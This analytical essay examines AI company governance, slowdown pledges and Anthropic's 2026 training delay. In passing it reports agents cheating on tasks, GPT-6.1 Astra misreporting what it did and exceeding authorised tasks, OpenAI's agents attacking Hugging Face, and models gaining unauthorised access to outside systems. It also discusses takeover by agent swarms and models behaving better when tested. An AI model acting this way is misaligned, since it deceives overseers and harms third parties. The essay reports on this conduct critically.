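The defence of these exceptions is Amodei's argument for staying in the race, that if one company stops alone, someone less careful takes the lead. The company that stops also can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. On this view, an unconditional promise to pause can make the world more dangerous than no promise at all.

Gan's model only partly supports this argument. When one of three identical companies in the model slowed drastically, its rivals slowed somewhat too, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 57%. A lone pause would make matters worse only if the company that paused were considerably safer than those that replaced it, or if its research also protected everyone else. Anthropic believes something like this about itself, but a policy that exempted any company that considers itself the most responsible would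 exempt nearly all of them.

OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 is a small piece of evidence that a company can pause even if its competitors don't. Anthropic did not join the pause, but OpenAI still released Astra by mid-October. A pause of months or years would be a much harder test.

Anthropic makes slowing down conditional on other developers also slowing down. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* described how much of the company's research and engineering AI had taken over, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a way to verify that other developers at or near the frontier had done the same.

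In the example of two companies competing for a prize of 100, such a pledge protects a careful company from ending up with 9 while its rival takes 81. It also reduces the temptation to cheat, because verification would expose a company that quietly sped up. But if every company made the pledge, none would have to pause until someone built a way to verify that the others had. Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a pause needs rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. It promised research on these questions. The pledge is also worded as a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour, which is weaker than a commitment.

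### How well companies kept the Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies turned the if-then idea into a shared promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish its safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. The other eight of the 20 included Mistral, Samsung and IBM. xAI had published only a draft, and it missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it released in August. The companies that published include most of the Western leaders in the race. But each set its own thresholds, so a company with lax thresholds could keep its commitments while taking large risks.

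Companies were less reliable about reporting on individual models:

| Model | Release in 2025 | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March, labelled experimental | A six-page document about three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April | None; OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July | About six weeks later |

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text gives companies some discretion, because it asks them to be transparent about how they carry out the commitments but sets no deadline for reporting on each model and lets them withhold sensitive commercial information. In 2023, Google and OpenAI also promised the White House that they would report on all significant new public releases, but they decided for themselves which releases were significant,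 as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

Customers learn little from a late report about a model they are already using, and outsiders lose one of their few chances to object before a launch. These companies faced public embarrassment, including from competitors, but no fines. A researcher at Anthropic, for example, publicly said it was reckless for xAI to release Grok 4 without documentation. xAI published its report some weeks later, though it may have been planning to anyway.

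New laws could discourage companies from breaking such promises, but the laws do not always cover the voluntary frameworks. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI published its own compliance framework in May 2026, while describing its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, which includes practices "beyond current legal requirements." A company might therefore weaken its voluntary promise without breaking the law.

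### Do public grades make safety pay?

Even if companies can excuse themselves from their own promises, outside comparison might at least discourage weak ones. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of independent experts grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. The December 2025 edition graded eight developers on 35 indicators, drawn from public documents and a survey of the companies. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, which could affect the index, although the panel sets the grades.

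In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Company | Safety Index, December 2025 | Runs in which the agent cheated, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
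| xAI | D | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The other four companies in the index, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, received a D or D−, and no company got above a D for its plans to control very powerful AI. xAI is broadly behind on both measures, but they are a year apart and measure different things. The gap between Google's two models also shows that a single grade for a company can hide large differences. Cheating is only one kind of failure. A model that rarely cheats could still be very good at hacking, and one that recognises a test might behave better during it. Gray Swan has worked with some of the companies it ranks, so its independence deserves scrutiny.

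Public grades seem to have had little effect on the lowest-graded companies. xAI and Meta each received a D in both July and December 2025. OpenAI rose from C to C+ over the same period, which may reflect better practices, fuller disclosure or a different set of indicators.

Grades might work indirectly, through job candidates. Amodei says some candidates tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic for its safety practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some applicants cite these practices because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care. The overestimate would still push rivals in a good direction, but only until they noticed it.

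Amodei's defence of Anthropic's record is also evidence against the idea that safety is profitable. In the essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an October 2026 dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Amodei's examples included delaying the Mythos model and filtering biology questions very aggressively, while Calvin's complaints included the rewritten scaling policy. If Amodei is right that those choices were costly, the market did not fully reward them.

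Customers have a direct reason to care about Gray Swan's figures, because an agent that cheats does bad work for them. A company can expect to sell more by fixing that problem. But customers lose almost nothing if the model helps a stranger build a weapon, and safeguards that block legitimate questions may irritate them. Public comparison is therefore most likely to reward the kinds of safety that benefit buyers, while the hazard externality falls mostly on other people.

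## Who inside a company can stop a launch

Public comparison does little to stop a model that sells well and endangers only third parties, so any delay has to come from inside the company. Directors can replace the chief executive, holders of special shares can replace the directors, and employees can refuse to work on the model or warn the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built unusual legal structures to let someone put safety ahead of profit, but a 2023 crisis at OpenAI showed how hard such power is to use.

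### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled that arm and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had no legal duty to increase shareholders' profits, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, and Altman had helped design the arrangement to shield OpenAI from market incentives.

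On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Five days after the dismissal, Altman returned as chief executive. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors who had voted to dismiss him, resigned. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had also voted to dismiss him but had since signed the employees' letter.

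The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it did not control what OpenAI needed to carry on without him. Employees held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion, and many expected to sell some soon. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had a licence to use OpenAI's models. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have built much the same systems there with no nonprofit board above them. The directors also gave almost no explanation for their decision, which made it hard for potential supporters to defend.

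The role of safety in Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is less clear. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a former board member, said in an interview that May that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If Toner is right, the board could not have stopped ChatGPT's release because it did not know about it beforehand.

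No OpenAI board has publicly tried to block a particular model. Blocking one would be a smaller step than removing a popular chief executive, and staff might resist it less.

### What the 2025 restructuring left with the foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake worth about $130 billion. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who won 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

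Under OpenAI's restructuring deal, the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

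The committee has a better tool than the 2023 board had, because it can hold back one model without dismissing anyone. But the tool depends on people who are willing to use it, and at the time of the deal the two boards were identical except for Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, who sat only on the foundation's board. If the same directors sit on both boards, they would largely be removing themselves if they used the foundation's power to remove the company's directors. Delaware required at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

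The foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate to delay a launch. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 5%, the foundation would lose $6.5 billion on paper, money it could otherwise spend on its charitable work. Its directors could sincerely believe that a launch serves the mission because it pays for medical research.

A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure supports the criticism. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring, called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the original proposal. Some pressure to use these powers may now come from outside, because California's November 2026 lawsuit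 names both the foundation and the company.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, is also a public benefit corporation, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects part of its board. The trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They may not directly hold company stock, so they don't personally lose money when a delay lowers its price.

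During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's trust elected one of the company's five directors. A spokesperson stressed then that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trust can now elect and remove a majority of the board, but according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it still cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to persuade its directors to do so or replace them with others who would.

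That takes longer than a vote by one board, and a launch can happen in the meantime. The trustees also need to hear about a dangerous model in time. Under the version of Anthropic's scaling policy in force until February 2026, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model could go ahead. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before proceeding, but they did not need the trust's approval.

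Anthropic's founders hold the other special share through a vehicle called Founder LLC, which received it when the company went public in November 2026. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. A majority of the seven founders directs that vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four of them can decide it. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together the seven control about 61% of the vote.

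This protects a cautious management from impatient investors, but it would also protect a reckless one. Shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a product, so the founders' share matters mainly because it stops ordinary shareholders from replacing the founders with people who would move faster. If the founders wanted to hurry, only the trust's directors could overrule them.

The trust kept its power over the board after the listing, but everyone else's stake now has a daily market price. Each founder kept about 240 million shares, so each loses about $240 million on paper for every dollar the share price falls. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so about $48 million of that would be a personal loss and the rest would come out of their charitable giving. Thousands of employees can also now see how the share price changes after a launch delay.

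The listing also brought some outside scrutiny, because a public company has to disclose its main risks and its results. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. An investor who bought shares after that warning has less reason to complain about a delayed launch.

The trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq rules. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. Its separate safety and risk committee consists of Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and so has experience with products that must pass safety trials before they can be sold.

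None of these arrangements is permanent. Fortune reported that the founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, and that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

### How much delay the law allows

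Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit, so they do not have to maximise profit. A director meets this duty if the decision is informed, free of personal conflict, and one that some people of sound judgment would approve.

A board easily meets that standard when it delays a dangerous model, and almost as easily when it launches one, as long as the directors looked at the evidence and had a reason. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. People harmed by the model cannot sue on this ground, so the law allows a board to be careful but does not let the people at risk require it.

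An ordinary company's board could justify delaying a launch by pointing to lawsuits, reputation or long-term value, and courts seldom second-guess a business decision made in good faith. Companies can also easily give up public benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI began with that status and dropped it in 2024, according to CNBC.

OpenAI's agreement with California bars its directors from giving any weight to shareholders' returns on safety and security issues, which makes it stricter on that point than both the general law and Anthropic's rules. But the bar applies only if someone treats a launch as a safety issue, and even then the directors could approve the launch by arguing that staying ahead serves the mission.

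| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The foundation | The trust chooses the majority; the founders' vote decides the rest |
| Who above management can halt a release | The company's board or the foundation's safety committee | The company's board |
| What directors weigh in a safety decision | Only the mission | Shareholders, the people affected and the public benefit |
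| What the outside body can do if the board refuses to act | Order the halt itself | Replace its directors |

### Who has stopped a model so far

Managers have made the known decisions to hold models back. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's management also delayed Astra because of its hacking ability, and Anthropic delayed Mythos. Published accounts do not attribute these decisions to the foundation's committee or Anthropic's trust.

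OpenAI went further in late September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the delayed Astra model. The company had meant to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks testers had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar".

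The cancellation shows that a safety team's results can stop a launch only weeks away. OpenAI lost little, however. It kept the underlying base model for later versions and planned to retrain the behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. By early December it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. An agent that lies to its user is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel as well as a safety one. The earlier delay of Astra is better evidence that managers will hold back a model that customers want, because the concern then was hacking ability, which mostly endangers people other than the customers.

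If managers make the decisions, it matters how freely their safety staff can disagree with them. OpenAI has moved some safety work out of separate teams and into the groups that build its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. Safety researchers who work beside the developers can catch a problem before it is expensive to fix. But they may report to people whose targets depend on the launch, and a separate team can object more easily. Three people with standing to object left OpenAI within a short period in 2026: its head of ethics, its former head of safety systems and the former leader of its mission alignment team. Their reasons may differ.

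### Employees who warn the public

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously.

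The letter argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, because governments know so little about what happens inside. Ordinary whistleblower protections mostly cover illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risk
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
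- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, since employees would judge for themselves when the other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Anthropic later promised in its scaling policy not to use agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns. Laws, including in California, have since added some protection, but most of what the letter asks for still depends on what companies choose to allow.

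The dispute over confidential information continues. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for policy violations involving sensitive information, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. What they shared and why is not public, so it is unclear whether the dismissals were retaliation or ordinary discipline.

The July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, was far larger, with 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, 267 of them anonymous. The total reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need "the option to buy time", and that the tools for slowing AI development across the whole frontier do not exist yet.

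The AI workers who signed the request asked the US government to help build tools that would make a slowdown possible if one ever becomes necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The request is modest. It does not ask any company to delay a model, and nobody who signed promised to stop work.

The statement is unusual for a staff protest because its signatories are so senior. Besides Amodei, they include four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. These people could delay a model at their own companies, but they asked a government for help. This fits the view that no company wants to slow down alone, which Leo Gao of OpenAI stated in a comment on the site. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to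 start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

### The autumn resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a language model. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In Coxon's account, many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

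Coxon had little to gain financially, since he left Anthropic after four months and its shares vest after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared that the pressure to compete would lead to cut corners later. His resignation is therefore good evidence of how people inside the companies think about the race, but it does not show that Anthropic broke its own rules.

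Anthropic said around that time that it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low. Few companies would let a manager say this in public, so staff at Anthropic do seem free to speak, but the company had heard the same fears before and kept building AI.

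David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticised the company for habitually releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. That approach suits software whose failures are small and reversible, but Robinson wanted safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. He also wanted new science to show that more capable models will behave when nobody is watching, before anyone builds them.

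OpenAI said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. Those steps address the speed of detection, but Robinson objected to relying on detection at all.

Others left for similar reasons. Joe Benton, who had worked on Anthropic's safety team, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had avoided a disaster on the scale of Hugging Face partly through luck. Benton wants companies to report incidents and near misses, and wants independent assessors to check companies against minimum standards. Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind's safety work, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026).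 Benton and Engels both went to METR.

### Leaving or staying

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter urging safety-minded staff to leave frontier companies. Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says he played down the risks for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he suspects that others are doing the same.

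Bengio also quotes Coxon on the "atmosphere of almost resignation" at the companies, where people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it safe. If everyone reasons that way, the race continues even though each person's choice looks sensible.

Bengio has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and the letter says that groups like it lack time and "people like you". The Canadian and German governments had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. Still, the money makes the advice more practical, because people who leave need somewhere to continue their research.

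Bengio grants that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is the best reason to stay. If the most cautious people resign, less cautious people may take over the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. This is Amodei's argument for staying in the race, applied to a single job, and it has the same weakness, since anyone can believe their replacement would be worse.

Whether employees do more good by staying or leaving depends heavily on their job. A tester whose results can block a release may do more good inside. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon makes models more capable, so that person's departure slows the company without reducing its safety work. Even for safety staff, much depends on whether managers act on their findings. A safety team without resources mainly improves the company's image, and Jan Leike said in 2024 that his team at OpenAI had struggled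 to get computing power.

People who leave an AI company for an independent evaluator lose daily access but gain the freedom to publish. The company can still limit what they study, as OpenAI did when it chose which period METR's researchers could examine in their review of the Hugging Face attack.

The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar trade-off in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a failing organisation can complain or leave, and their complaints carry more weight when they could realistically leave. But the people who care most are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses its best critics. On this view, a credible threat to resign can achieve more than a quiet resignation or a petition that carries no threat.

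Employees can have great power when they threaten to resign together. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used such a threat to bring back their chief executive and protect the value of their shares. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a letter opposing Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, and Palantir, a company that sells data software to governments, reportedly took over the work.

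## Anthropic slows its own training, autumn 2026

When one company stops, as Google did with Project Maven, another can continue the work. Dario Amodei faced this problem on a larger scale in September 2026, when he called for AI development to slow down. His plan therefore begins with a step Anthropic could take alone and ends with one that requires the Chinese government's participation.

### Two reasons and three steps

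Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. The first of his two reasons for slowing down is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, involves people less and less, and Amodei fears that it could outrun their ability to understand and control the results.

The second reason is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little economic damage, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He asks every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own. Anthropic had some reason to do so. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*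 (2026), the company disclosed in its share prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests.

Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.
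2. Companies in democratic countries agree, with government support where necessary, on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Evaluators come first because a limit on speed is worth little if nobody can tell whether a company is keeping to it, though evaluators alone do not slow companies down.

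In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents or carry out significant deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

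This is a good argument about laboratory research, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to write laws and train inspectors, neither of which requires a deceptive model to study. The argument also implies that companies should slow down when models are nearly dangerous, which is when being first is worth most. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, one of its executives said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

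### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

Anthropic took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous bets before they hurt the public. An AI company likewise knows things about its unreleased models that nobody else does.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share these details when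 the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

METR's right to publish matters as much as its access. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can remove only passages in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may complain publicly about a cut as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

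Evaluators had to bargain for these rights. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. CNA points out that the companies still choose their own evaluators.

Anthropic concedes that the comparison with bank examiners is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said six people cannot audit a frontier company, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some things unreviewed.

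Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

An earlier project shows how much a company can hide when it has the right to redact. Between August and October, METR studied how fast Anthropic's research was moving, under an agreement that let Anthropic remove anything from the report. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating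 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

That defence is reasonable up to a point. Rivals deciding whether to slow down need to know how fast Anthropic is moving, but not how it does so. METR published an estimate of the speed. It also said that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could not have corrected the company's own account without access to internal data.

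### The delay, the wait and the staff moves

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because the company had decided that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for the next generation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage of the announcement. Much of the extra time is meant for protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

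Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment.

The company has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It trains its most sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and is holding back general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. The staff moves may matter more than the delay if they last beyond January, because they shift people from capabilities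 to safety research. How much they slow Anthropic depends on how many people remain on its capabilities teams.

### How a waiting period could slow self-improvement

Suppose a new model needs 120 days to help produce its successor, and each successor works twice as fast. The following generations would take 60 days, 30 days, 15 days and so on. Including the first 120 days, the total would never exceed 240 days, so in theory an unlimited number of generations could arrive within eight months. Chip shortages or the time needed for training would limit this process long before that point, but people could still lose track of what was happening.

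Now suppose each model has to wait before it starts work on its successor. No generation can then take less time than the wait.

| Waiting period | Days taken by the first five generations | Generations finished in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120, 60, 30, 15, 7.5 | Unlimited on paper |
| 14 days | 134, 74, 44, 29, 21.5 | 8 |
| 60 days | 180, 120, 90, 75, 67.5 | 2 |
| 90 days | 210, 150, 120, 105, 97.5 | 2 |

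A 14-day wait lengthens the first generation by 12% but makes the fifth take nearly three times as long. The rule therefore slows development only slightly while progress is slow, and more as progress accelerates. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait also gives people time to examine a model before it influences the next one, so they are more likely to catch flaws before they are passed on.

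The table assumes that all work on the successor stops during the wait, but researchers could keep using the previous model, whose 14-day wait is already over. If that model could produce a successor in under two weeks, the rule would no longer guarantee people time to catch up, and this may be when they need it most.

Even a 14-day wait is a meaningful interruption. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The models finished a month or two apart, so a 14-day wait takes up a good part of the time between them, and a 90-day wait would exceed it. It is unclear whether Anthropic would say that each of those models advanced the frontier.

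### What slowing down cost

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. However, Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei says will recover some of the lost time.

The delay also looks smaller given how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Staff using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR cautioned that such reports are hard to interpret.

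At twice the old speed, a year contains 104 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate, or 92 if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks. So even after slowing down, the company was still moving far faster than in 2025. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own scaling policy. McCandlish has promised a company report on where it stands.

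Anthropic also kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who manages products for Anthropic's research, told CNBC. That is consistent with what Amodei had proposed. But pretraining comes first, so delaying it postpones revenue that was still some way off, which is a smaller sacrifice than holding back a finished model. Amodei has said that withholding Mythos earlier in the year likely gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

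Investors had also known about the delay for a month when the essay appeared. Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 disclosed that the company had recently put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The prospectus listed the decision among the risks to investors, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, while the essay presented much the same fact as evidence of responsibility. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a sacrifice for safety is a risk to profits.

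On the day of the essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to WPXI. That was a paper gain of roughly $3.5 billion for each founder. MSCI, an index company, added the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it, so the essay doesn't account for the whole rise. Still, there is no sign in the price that investors saw the delay as a serious loss.

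### Can outsiders check any of this?

Tech Trenches raises the most direct objection, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the size of the delay rests on the company's word.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and needed its staff and computers for the later stages of training anyway. This is possible, since METR found that one training run ended in September or October, though a company with several teams can prepare one model while it finishes another. Another commenter replied that a false claim made this publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower.

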